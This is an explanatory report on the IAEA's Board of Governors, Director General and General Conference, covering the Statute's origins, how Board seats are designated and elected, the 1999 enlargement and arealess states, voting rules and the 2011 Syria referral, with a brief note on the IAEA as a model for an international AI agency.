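# How the IAEA's Board of Governors and Director General work in practice, and what an AI agency could learn from them

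## The agency, its governing organs and its chief

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and it checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. In 2025 they included nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency had 182 member states in September 2026, after Timor-Leste joined, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member*. All the members meet once a year in the General Conference. A Board of Governors made up of 35 member states takes most decisions between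 those meetings, and a Director General heads the staff, known as the Secretariat.

### How the Statute came about

The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, grew out of a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in which President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help move plutonium and enriched uranium from weapons stockpiles into civilian use. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) traced the negotiations that followed, which both men had worked on for the American side. Eight states produced a first draft in August 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained separately until that November, when the Soviets joined an enlarged group of twelve, which finished a second draft in April 1956. A conference of 82 states then debated the text for more than a month and adopted it unanimously, and seventy of them signed it on 26 October 1956. The Statute needed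 eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. It took effect on 29 July 1957 (MCIS CNS, *NPT Briefing Book 2010*, 2010).

The order in which states entered the talks explains much about who holds power in the agency. Only the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union made fissionable material in quantity, and they expected to give help, not to ask for it. A middle group had uranium ore or technical skill, and most future members had neither. The few states that would make nearly all the contributions also wrote the early drafts alone, so they gave what Bechhoefer and Stein call "preponderant authority" to the Board, where they were sure of seats. Morehead Patterson, the chief American negotiator, gave the more neutral reason that the membership as a whole could not handle the day-to-day technical problems.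 That is a fair argument for a small executive body, but it does not settle who should sit on it.

In the UN debate of 1955, Indonesia's delegate warned against a new division of the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and developing countries won some concessions when the full conference met the next year. An amendment from Indonesia and Pakistan let the General Conference discuss anything within the scope of the Statute (76 votes to none, with 4 abstentions) and decide any matter that the Board chose to refer to it (63 to 1, with 14 abstentions). The first draft had also given the Board "complete authority" to carry out the agency's functions and determine its policies. The final text omits the word "complete" and the phrase about policies, but the Board kept that authority in substance. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct how the Board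 has since grown from 23 members to 35.

### Which organ decides what

Under the IAEA's Statute most large decisions take two steps, and the Board usually controls the first.

| Matter | First step | Second step | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | The outgoing Board designates 13 members | The General Conference elects 22 | VI |
| Director General | The Board appoints | The General Conference approves | VII |
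| Budget | The Director General drafts estimates; the Board submits them | The General Conference approves them or sends them back | XIV |
| New members | The Board recommends | The General Conference approves | IV |
| Breach of safeguards | Inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board | The Board makes the finding and informs all members and the UN | XII |
| Suspension of a member | The Board recommends | The General Conference suspends | XIX |

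The General Conference can reject what the Board proposes, but it can rarely substitute its own decision. If it dislikes the budget, it returns the estimates with recommendations and the Board tries again. It cannot appoint a Director General whom the Board has not chosen. Article V leaves it free to discuss and recommend, which matters because a Board that ignored a large majority of the membership would face political consequences elsewhere. The Conference has even less say over safeguards. It approves the agency's reports to the United Nations, but Article V exempts reports of non-compliance, which the Board sends on its own authority. The Board also approves each state's safeguards agreement and the publication of the agency's safety standards. This division of powers gives the Conference much less control over policy than allAfrica implied when it called the Conference the agency's principal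 policymaking forum.

Under Article VII, the Director General is the "chief administrative officer", appoints the staff, and works under the authority and control of the Board. Yet neither he nor his staff may take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. The Board as a body may therefore direct him, but no single government on the Board may. Because the Board consists entirely of governments, this distinction is harder to maintain in informal dealings than to state in the statute.

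Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019. The term "administrative officer" describes his work poorly. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* recounts how he personally led missions to nuclear plants in wartime Ukraine and helped arrange local ceasefires for repairs, which Moscow regarded as beyond his authority. In late 2026 he was a candidate for Secretary-General of the United Nations, and Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación* reported that he was fourth after the tenth informal poll in the Security Council.

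### The Board's year and who prepares it

The Board generally meets five times a year, in March, June, September (twice) and November, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The IAEA's *Policy-making Bodies* page and NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2024) list the last meeting in December, but the Board met in November in both 2021 and 2026.

Each meeting has its regular business. In March the Board considers the yearly reviews of nuclear safety, security and technology. The agenda that the IAEA (2026) announced for 2–6 March 2026 also included recurring disputes over North Korea, Syria, Iran, Ukraine, and the nuclear material for the submarines that Australia is to acquire under AUKUS, its pact with Britain and the United States. In June the Board considers reports on the previous year, including the annual report and the Safeguards Implementation Report, both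 of which the IAEA (2016) listed for that June's meeting. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) records that the outgoing Board also designates the most technologically advanced states for the following year in June, because the Statute requires it to do so at least sixty days before the General Conference.

The Board meets twice in September, once before the Conference and once after it. At the first meeting it handles business such as applications for membership, as listed in *The United States at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, September 2020* (2020). At the second, a Board with newly elected members chooses its Chair and two Vice-Chairs. In 2026 the Conference ran from 14 to 18 September and the new Board was due to meet on the 21st, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*. In November the Board hears from its committee on technical assistance,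 an item also listed in Vindobona's *What's on the Agenda for the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2021). The Chair, the Director General or any single Board member can call a meeting at other times, normally at 72 hours' notice, and an agency member without a Board seat can do so over an urgent matter of inspectors' access.

Almost everything the governors read comes from the Secretariat. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Director General draws up the provisional agenda in consultation with the Chair. Any member of the agency, whether or not it sits on the Board, may have an item included, so he cannot keep a subject off the agenda. Supporting papers go out at least 72 hours ahead, and the most important ones, such as the draft budget, at least 45 days ahead. Draft resolutions go to the Director General, who as a rule circulates them no later than the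 day before the meeting. The Board may not vote on a proposal that costs money until he has reported on the cost. He attends every meeting and may speak with the Chair's permission, but has no vote. His staff write the summary record after each meeting, and governments have three weeks to send corrections.

None of this lets the Director General decide anything, but it does let him speak first, both to the Board and to the public. The Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise. Its March 2026 meeting was scheduled to open at 10 a.m. on a Monday, and the governors had until Friday to finish. The agency planned to release Grossi's introductory statement once he had delivered it, and he was due to speak to journalists at 12:30 p.m. that Monday. Reporters would therefore have his account of the issues days before the Board had finished its work on them.

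### Safeguards, and the path of a report

Safeguards depend on states' consent. Under the Statute, the agency applies them to projects that it assists, and otherwise only where states ask for them. Most states have in effect asked by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each of these countries then concludes a safeguards agreement with the agency. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accepts safeguards plant by plant, and the Board's agenda in March 2026 included an agreement for the fifth unit at Pakistan's Chashma power station.

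In a hypothetical case, a state runs a small fuel plant and declares that it holds 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, check that the seals are intact, compare the camera recordings with the plant's books and wipe surfaces to collect dust for laboratory analysis. They can account for only 480 kilograms, or the dust contains a kind of uranium that the state never declared. The explanation may be innocent, such as a weighing error or second-hand equipment that arrived contaminated. The inspectors ask the state to explain, and the matter ends there if the answer is good.

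If no good answer comes, Article XII sets out the next steps. The inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's rights of membership. These are the agency's only penalties. Anything heavier, such as binding sanctions, has to come from the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each hold a veto.

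Inspectors establish what is in the drums, but the 35 governments on the Board judge whether that amounts to a breach. The Board can also act without finding a breach. In June 2024, as Kommersant notes, it passed a resolution demanding that Iran give a technically credible explanation for uranium traces at two undeclared sites.

The Director General may also report to the Board what the agency does not know, even when it cannot show that any material is missing. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that the agency sent governments a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026 and that Grossi addressed the Board five days later. According to the Turkish report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*, he said the agency could not conclude that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful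 use unless Iran provided information and access. This is different from saying that Iran had diverted any.

### The groups in Vienna

Governments usually agree on their positions for these meetings in political groups, which are distinct from the eight geographical areas the Statute uses to distribute Board seats. The IAEA encourages this. For example, it set aside rooms for the weekend before the 2024 General Conference and "strongly urged" members to use them for group meetings, to reach early agreement on organisational matters.

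The Western states are the United States, the members of the European Union and allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia. EU members usually take a common position and win other countries' support for it. Eleven other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, joined the statement on Board membership that the EEAS published in June 2026. The Western states are the group most used to winning on the Board. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the government in Tehran, wrote in November 2024 that, going by earlier votes, proposals backed by the main Western countries pass easily.

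Most developing countries belong to two overlapping coalitions. The Group of 77 was founded in 1964, now has well over a hundred members, and works with China under the name "G77 and China". In Vienna it speaks mainly about technical assistance and money. The Non-Aligned Movement, formed during the Cold War by states outside the two military blocs, has mostly the same members and concentrates on political questions, including safeguards and the Middle East. Both continue the argument that Indonesia's delegate began in 1955.

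Russia and China are not an official group, but they often act together, sometimes with Iran. At the 2025 General Conference, the three proposed a joint draft resolution and then withdrew it under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. China thus has two sets of partners, one for development and one for great-power disputes. The Soviet Union was among the states that wrote a strong Board into the Statute, but Russia is now often in the minority there.

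### Why the IAEA comes up in debates about AI

Much of the present debate about an international AI agency goes back to a May 2023 post by three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably eventually need something like an IAEA, an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The IAEA is an appealing model partly because Washington and Moscow agreed on it in the middle of the Cold War, while both were building nuclear weapons. Its Statute also combines inspection with help in using nuclear technology, which gave states without the technology a reason to sign. And there is a fixed procedure for taking an inspector's technical findings to the Security Council. OpenAI's proposal, a short passage in a short post, described what the new agency's inspectors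 would do but not who would govern them.

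## Who sits on the Board

Under Article VI of the Statute, the outgoing Board designates some of the Board's 35 members for one year, and the General Conference elects the rest for two. The designated seats go to the IAEA members most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials", which mainly means uranium. The outgoing Board first designates the ten most advanced members in the world. It then adds the most advanced member from each of the following areas that has none of the ten: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. The number of designated seats therefore varies with how many areas the ten leave uncovered, and is currently thirteen.

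Twenty of the 22 elected seats belong to particular areas. Latin America has five, Western Europe and Africa have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The Middle East and South Asia, which count as one area, have two. South East Asia and the Pacific has one, as does the Far East. North America has none, but its only two members, the United States and Canada, both hold designated seats. Of the two remaining elected seats, one rotates among the three Asian areas, and the other among Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific. A state that has held one of the twenty area seats cannot be elected to another for the next term, but designated members can return every year.

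### The Board of 2025–26

The Board that sat from September 2025 to September 2026 had 35 members. The Conference elected eleven of them in 2024 (IAEA, 2024) and eleven more in 2025 (IAEA, 2025), which leaves thirteen that the outgoing Board had designated. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) gives the same membership list as the IAEA's 2025 announcement.

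| Area | Designated | Elected 2024–26 | Elected 2025–27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | – | – | 2 |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina, Colombia, Venezuela | Chile, Peru | 6 |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands | Italy, Luxembourg | Belgium, Portugal | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Georgia | Lithuania, Romania | 4 |
| Africa | South Africa | Ghana, Morocco, Egypt (rotating seat) | Niger, Togo | 6 |
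| Middle East and South Asia | India | Pakistan | Jordan, Saudi Arabia (one in the rotating seat) | 4 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Thailand | – | 2 |
| Far East | China, Japan | – | Philippines | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 11 | 35 |

Brazil, South Africa and Australia seem to have held their seats as the leaders of otherwise uncovered areas, and the other ten designated states as the world's "most advanced". But the numbers would also add up if Brazil ranked among the ten and India held the seat for its area. According to Mayhew, the Board has told the General Conference only once, in 1957, which designated members held seats for their worldwide rank and which for leading their area.

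In September 2026 the Conference replaced the 2024 group. Kommersant reported that it elected Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden. Malaysia and New Zealand both belong to South East Asia and the Pacific, which has only one elected seat of its own, so one of them must have taken the rotating seat that Egypt gave up. That leaves Africa with five seats instead of six. The Statute guarantees it only five, although allAfrica wrote of six reserved seats.

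### "Most advanced" without a measure

The Statute contains no test of nuclear advancement, and members have repeatedly failed to agree on one. In 1969 Belgium wanted to count installed generating capacity and fuel-cycle industry. In 1988 a working group compared sharing out seats by the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research, source materials and financial contributions. Mayhew quotes its conclusion that looking for any single touchstone was futile. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) prints a list of thirteen criteria from the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute, which deliberately left out the ability to make nuclear weapons because the agency deals with peaceful uses. Other delegations found the list useful but did not adopt it.

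An expert group that began work in 1995 got furthest. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) lists the group's indicators under seven headings and marks how measurable each one is. Some can be counted or added up, such as the number of power reactors or the output of enriched uranium. Whether a country has an independent nuclear regulator is closer to a yes-or-no question. "Commitment to universal nuclear disarmament" is marked as hard to evaluate at all. The group largely agreed on which indicators to use, though it was divided over whether to include money paid to the agency or membership of the NPT. It could not agree how much each indicator should count.

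The weights matter most because they decide which states win seats. Australia mines a great deal of uranium but has no nuclear power stations, so it does well if mining counts for a lot and badly if reactors do. India has a large nuclear industry but has never joined the NPT. Almost any set of weights would hurt some state that already has a designated seat, and that state would have a vote on adopting them. This probably explains the deadlock better than technical difficulty does. The Board's Chair in 1997 doubted that agreement on weights was necessary "or perhaps even possible", and suggested using the indicators as loose guidelines.

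What the Board does instead is follow custom. In 1995 the consultative group on Article VI recognised that the existing practice of "designating members to the Board in alphabetical order" was satisfactory for the time being. Alphabetical order cannot pick anyone, so the phrase presumably describes how the Board lists its choices, without ranking them. The choices themselves change very little:

- In 1957 ten states held seats for their technology: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. All ten, with Russia in the Soviet place, held designated seats in 2025–26, although South Africa had lost its seat in 1977 and later recovered it.
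- Of the twelve states designated in 1973, only Italy was missing from the designated list in 2025–26. China and the Netherlands were the additions.
- The 2025–26 Board divided its designated seats among the eight areas exactly as the Board of 1997 had.

The United States openly described the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members" as early as 1969. It is much harder for a newcomer to get in. A 1995 proposal would have raised the worldwide group from ten to twelve, on the understanding that South Korea and Ukraine would take the new places. Five delegations supported it, and thirty years later neither country was on the Board in any capacity.

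Some neighbours do take turns in a designated seat. In Mayhew's lists of past Boards, Brazil was designated and Argentina elected in 1957, the reverse was true in 1963, and they had swapped back by 1973. Brazil's move to an elected seat in September 2026, just as Argentina's elected term ran out, looks like another swap. Taking turns lets both countries stay on the Board almost continuously, even though the Statute forbids two elected terms in a row.

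### Taking turns for the elected seats

Before the Conference meets, the members of each area normally decide among themselves whose turn it is to serve. They follow their own procedures, which the Statute does not cover. If an area puts forward only as many candidates as it has seats, the election is a formality.

How long a state waits for an elected seat depends heavily on its area. On a list of states that the Board's Chair drew up in 1997, Latin America and Eastern Europe each had 20 members, one of which was designated. The other 19 states in each area shared the elected seats, five in Latin America and three in Eastern Europe. Terms last two years, so on average 2.5 seats open each year in Latin America and 1.5 in Eastern Europe. Under strict rotation, a Latin American state would start a new term every seven or eight years, and an Eastern European one roughly every thirteen. Romania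 waited longer, returning to the Board in 2025 for the first time since 2010, according to Romania Insider's *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010* (2025).

The inequality already existed in 1977, when Pakistan calculated that the average interval was over nine years in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia, and under six elsewhere. African governments had by then been complaining about their share of Board seats for two decades.

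### From 23 seats to 35

The first draft of the Statute proposed a Board of sixteen: five major contributors of technology and nuclear material, five other leading producers, and only six elected members. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". When the group of twelve revised the draft in Washington, its members argued mostly about how many seats to reserve. Belgium, then one of the main sources of uranium, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them. Burma had warned of a monopoly, and Egypt wanted any state that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. India proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the group adopted the idea with small changes.

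The result was a Board of 23. Ten members would be designated for their technology, two as producers of raw material and one as a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference would elect the other ten, so the designated members would have a majority. At the larger conference that autumn, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment guaranteeing two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which then counted as a single area. Mexico replied that Latin America would then want a guarantee too, and the amendment failed.

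Three of the ten elected seats belonged to no particular area, but some governments believed that a private understanding had already settled which regions would get them. South Africa's governor later said that the Washington negotiators had an unwritten agreement to give one to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. In the first election, in 1957, Guatemala and Peru won the two seats meant for Latin America, but Turkey won the third and Morocco, the African candidate, lost. The negotiators could not enforce their agreement because the vote was by secret ballot in a much larger body, which included dozens of governments that had never been party to it.

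By 1960 the Conference was asking for an amendment. In February 1961 the Soviet Union argued for a more drastic change, dividing the whole Board into equal thirds for socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. It said this would reflect the world "as it actually was" and end what it called the automatic majority of the Western powers, but it never submitted a formal text. The Board instead backed a proposal from Iraq and Mexico to add two elected seats and guarantee three of the elected seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. Only Argentina said it would vote against the proposal.

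The 1961 Conference adopted the amendment by acclamation but again failed to elect an African state to the Board at the same session. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some governors described as second-class membership. The amendment took effect in February 1963, and the Board grew to 25 members.

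The second enlargement followed from the NPT of 1968, because states without nuclear weapons wanted a larger say in the body that would inspect them. A committee spent a year on the question and ended with eight rival texts. Pakistan suggested that any permanent seats should go to the states with nuclear weapons. The two main proposals were a larger Board, favoured by Western and many developing countries, and a smaller one, favoured by the Soviet Union. Soviet allies objected to the number of permanent places for Western Europe. The Board sent the five surviving proposals to the General Conference without a recommendation, and the Conference approved the larger Board by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

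That amendment took effect in June 1973. It abolished the special seats for raw-material producers, made Africa a separate area and combined the Middle East with South Asia. Most importantly, it gave elected members a clear majority for the first time.

| Board | Designated | Elected | Total | Members of the agency | Share of members with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
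| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2026 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 182 | 19% |
| 2026, if the 1999 amendment were in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 182 | 24% |

The only seat added to the Board since 1973 was for China. When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend raising the worldwide group from nine members to ten. The change did not formally take effect until 1990, but China had a designated seat from 1984. Delegates noticed the contrast with the proposed extra elected seats for developing countries, which they had by then been arguing about for seven years.

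### The enlargement of 1999

The seven-year argument began in 1977, when Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Africa then had 23% of the agency's members (25 of 109) but 15% of the Board's seats. The United States answered that technology and financial support should count alongside geography. Niger thought it absurd that the areas with the main uranium producers should struggle to be heard. The sponsors later cut their request to one seat for each region but still could not get consensus.

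Opponents of a bigger Board had practical objections as well as interests to protect. In the mid-1980s, when several European states were proposing 44 seats, an American paper warned that consensus would be harder to reach, the Chair would come under more pressure and costs would rise. Italy, Spain and three other European countries replied that more members would share responsibility for the agency's work. Belgium said that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", meaning enough votes to defeat any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. On a Board of 35, twelve votes are enough if everyone votes, and the designated members have thirteen.

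In 1997 the Board's Chair proposed a single package of 41 seats, the expert group's indicators as guidelines, and a list assigning every member state to an area. The African Group put forward its own text, and the package failed. Japan then supplied the basis for a compromise, and in October 1999 the Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. Five of the eight new seats would be designated, and so would go to states with advanced nuclear industries. The amendment would give more member states a seat, but it would also raise the designated share from 37% to 42%.

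The amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of the agency's members have accepted it, which is the usual rule for amendments. The Board must also adopt a list that puts every member state in one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm the list, in each case by 90% of those present and voting. Any later change to the list would need consensus within the areas affected. Slovenia drafted these safeguards for the list, and they gave Arab governments much of what they had asked for the year before.

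The first condition is getting harder to meet, because the number of acceptances required is rising faster than the number of states accepting the amendment. Sixty states had accepted it by 2017 and 68 by 2025, a rate of one a year. The threshold is two-thirds of the agency's members, and the agency keeps admitting new ones. It rose from 96 acceptances in 2007 to 120 in 2025, which is more than one a year. With 182 members, it is now 122.

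The second condition may be harder still. If all 35 governors vote, four votes against are enough to defeat the list. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia were all on the Board in 2025–26, so these four Arab governments could have stopped any list that put Israel in the Middle East. When Mayhew asked several states whether a draft existed, some said such a list would be politically untouchable and others said there were several drafts. The states that lack an area have the most to gain, but they apply little pressure because most of them have not accepted the amendment themselves. Iran now considers the text outdated and wants to rethink the whole structure.

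### States without an area

A state must belong to an area to be elected to the Board, but the Statute does not say who decides which area a state belongs to. The Secretariat has no power to assign one. The existing members of an area may admit a newcomer or leave its application unanswered indefinitely. States without an area are known as "arealess". They pay contributions and accept the same obligations as other members, but they cannot stand for election. Under the Statute, the Board could designate one of them as one of the ten most advanced members, since those seats do not depend on area, but it would have to depart from its usual list.

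Israel is the hardest case. The 1997 list placed it in its geographic area, the Middle East and South Asia. In 1998 Kuwait wrote for the Arab Group that it could accept any solution that kept Israel out of that area until there was a comprehensive peace. In 1996 Morocco had compared Israel's position to that of South Africa, which the African Group excluded under apartheid and welcomed back afterwards. On this view, an area is a political group that may set conditions for entry. The Board's Chair took the opposite view in 1997, writing that the areas existed purely for elections and that leaving a member outside them violated the sovereign equality promised in the Statute. (A later section covers Israel's other disputes in the agency.)

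Most states without an area group have nothing to do with that conflict. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) reports that Kazakhstan compiled the first official list of these states, which named 17: Kazakhstan, Israel, the four other Central Asian republics, Cambodia, Laos, Bahrain, Nepal, Brunei and six Pacific island states. In September 2023 the General Conference passed a Kazakh resolution by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Its 56 co-sponsors included the United States, China and the whole European Union. But the resolution could only encourage the area groups to be flexible and endorse a "Group of Friends" to look for a solution.

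At the next Conference, Kazakhstan's delegate called the resolution a milestone (IAEA, 2024). The Friends circulated two ideas. Under the first, an area that had ignored a state's application would give that state one of its elected seats for a single term. The second assigned states to areas, with Israel in Western Europe and Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe. Neither idea was adopted.

Just before the 2025 Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would run for the Far East's seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. The contest threatened to take over the meeting, so delegates negotiated a compromise, partly on the floor of the hall. The Philippines kept the seat, and in return Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless someone objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a separate decision on its own membership, perhaps so that any government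 wanting to keep it out would have to do so openly. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, was admitted after trying for more than thirty years to join an area. Earlier proposals or decisions had put it in the Middle East and South Asia, in 1997, and in Eastern Europe, in the Friends' paper.

Others have less leverage, and existing members have a reason to hesitate about admitting them. The Friends wanted to put seven states, from Brunei to Vanuatu, into South East Asia and the Pacific. On the 1997 list that area had eight members, including Australia with its designated seat. If the other seven take strict turns, and the area is credited with a third of each rotating seat, each starts a term about every eight years. Seven more members would double the wait to about seventeen. In March 2026 the group told the Board that it supported further talks and a consensus solution, but also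 that it was committed to "established practice" (*Restoration of Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States*, Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, 2026). An earlier Board Chair had conceded in a farewell speech, published by the Ghana Embassy, that the talks were not easy.

Twelve states still belonged to no area in September 2026, according to Mayhew. No reported decision of that month's General Conference assigned them to one, and none of the eleven states it elected to the Board came from the list of 17. Kazakhstan will also have to wait for a seat, because none available to the Far East opens until September 2027.

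### Capability as a claim to a seat

The argument for giving seats to technologically advanced states is that an agency without them would have little to govern. In the 1950s, these states were expected to provide the material, equipment and expertise. A state that is sure of its seat also has less reason to leave when it loses a vote. In June 2026, for instance, the United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored a resolution on Iran that Russia and China opposed, according to Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). All six held designated seats, so Russia and China knew they would still be on the Board for the next vote. China's entry in 1984 is the best evidence that the arrangement helps bring in powerful states, although China may well have had other reasons to join.

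In the 1956 negotiations, India objected to a Board on which designated states would outnumber elected ones. Its delegate said that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The enlargement of 1973 removed that majority, but the designated states kept their permanent place, and each year they help choose the next designated states, usually themselves. The original justification for designated seats has also weakened. The negotiators of Article VI expected the Board to distribute nuclear material that its leading members had donated. Since the NPT, the Board's most important work has been judging whether other states comply with safeguards, and having many reactors does not make a government a fairer judge.

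India's own position changed after it received a designated seat on the first Board. By 1969 its delegate was endorsing the need for the most advanced states to participate "directly and continuously". This lends some support to the claim that a guaranteed seat makes a government loyal to the institution. It also helps explain why reform is so slow, because a critic that becomes powerful enough to change the formula usually already benefits from it.

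## How the Board reaches decisions

Each governor has one vote, whatever the size of the country's nuclear industry, unless the country has lost its vote over unpaid contributions. Most decisions need a simple majority of the governors "present and voting", which under the Board's rules means only those who vote yes or no. Governors who abstain count as not voting. A tie defeats the proposal. A quorum is two-thirds of the governors, or 24 out of 35.

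The IAEA's Statute requires a two-thirds majority in the Board only for deciding the amount of the budget. The Board's own rules also require one for appointing the Director General, changing the rules themselves, and reopening a proposal within four months of its adoption or rejection. Neither requires one for finding that a state has breached its safeguards agreement, so a simple majority can report a state to the UN Security Council, as the Board did with Iran on 9 September 2026 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

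Abstentions and absences lower the number of yes votes a resolution needs. If all 35 governors vote yes or no, a resolution needs 18 yes votes to pass. If 11 abstain and one is absent, it needs 12. Sponsors can therefore succeed by persuading doubtful governments to abstain or stay away, even without winning their support.

### From draft to vote: Syria in 2011

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, which the United States later said was a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium. Syria denied this and gave the agency little help for three years. On 24 May 2011 Yukiya Amano, then Director General, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Thirteen countries then sponsored a draft resolution to find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. *A Bridge Too Far?* (2011), written by the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs for Arms Control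 Wonk, follows the draft to the vote. Hibbs was in Vienna that week.

The draft resolution on Syria was already circulating when the Board met on Monday 6 June. Its sponsors were European countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and South Korea, and by all accounts they already had a simple majority. They left the draft open to amendment until the vote, and Hibbs expected them to soften it to win more support. The United States considered finding Syria in non-compliance without an immediate referral. But the sponsors canvassed other delegations and learned that the weaker text would change only one abstention to a yes, so they kept the original.

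The debate began late on Thursday morning. The Board may invite states without a seat to its meetings. Syria's ambassador spoke for about fifty minutes, and Egypt, which also had no seat that year, spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement. The governors voted at about four in the afternoon. The Board normally votes by a show of hands, but any governor can ask for a roll call. In a roll call, the Chair draws a country's name by lot, and the governors answer in alphabetical order from that country. The Chair may also let governors explain their votes, unless they sponsored the proposal.

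The Board adopted the resolution on Syria by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs 2011) describes this as a margin of nearly three to one, and Hibbs pointed out on the blog that fewer than half the Board had voted in favour. The eleven abstainers could have defeated the resolution by all voting against it, since it would have failed on a 17–17 tie.

Their reasons varied. Some thought "very likely" too weak a basis for a referral, and Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* quotes one diplomat who called the legal basis "fragile". Others disliked the agency's reliance on American intelligence, less than a decade after the false claims about weapons in Iraq. Many also noticed that the preamble contained the phrase "international peace and security", which the UN Charter uses when it authorises sanctions or force. Russia argued that a building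 that no longer existed could not threaten anyone. Western governments answered that letting Syria off would damage the whole safeguards system. Russia and China voted against the referral and both hold vetoes in the Security Council, so the sponsors could win the Board vote with little prospect of the Council acting on it.

Much of the lobbying for such votes takes place in capitals, because governors act on their governments' instructions. Before the Board considered a Russian plan for a reserve of reactor fuel in November 2009, the US State Department's *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009) asked American embassies to seek support for it. US Embassy Beijing's *China Tentatively Supports Angarsk Nuclear Fuel Reserve* (2009) records China's response a week before the meeting. In November 2024, Iran's foreign minister likewise telephoned his counterparts in six countries on the Board, including Brazil,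 South Africa and Pakistan, to argue against a Western resolution, Iran International reported.

### The "spirit of Vienna"

The Board settles most of its business without a vote. The Chair and a proposal's sponsors consult governments and groups beforehand. The Chair then asks the meeting whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the decision stands. The voting rules do not mention this procedure. Diplomats call the habit behind it the "spirit of Vienna", which the Board developed only later.

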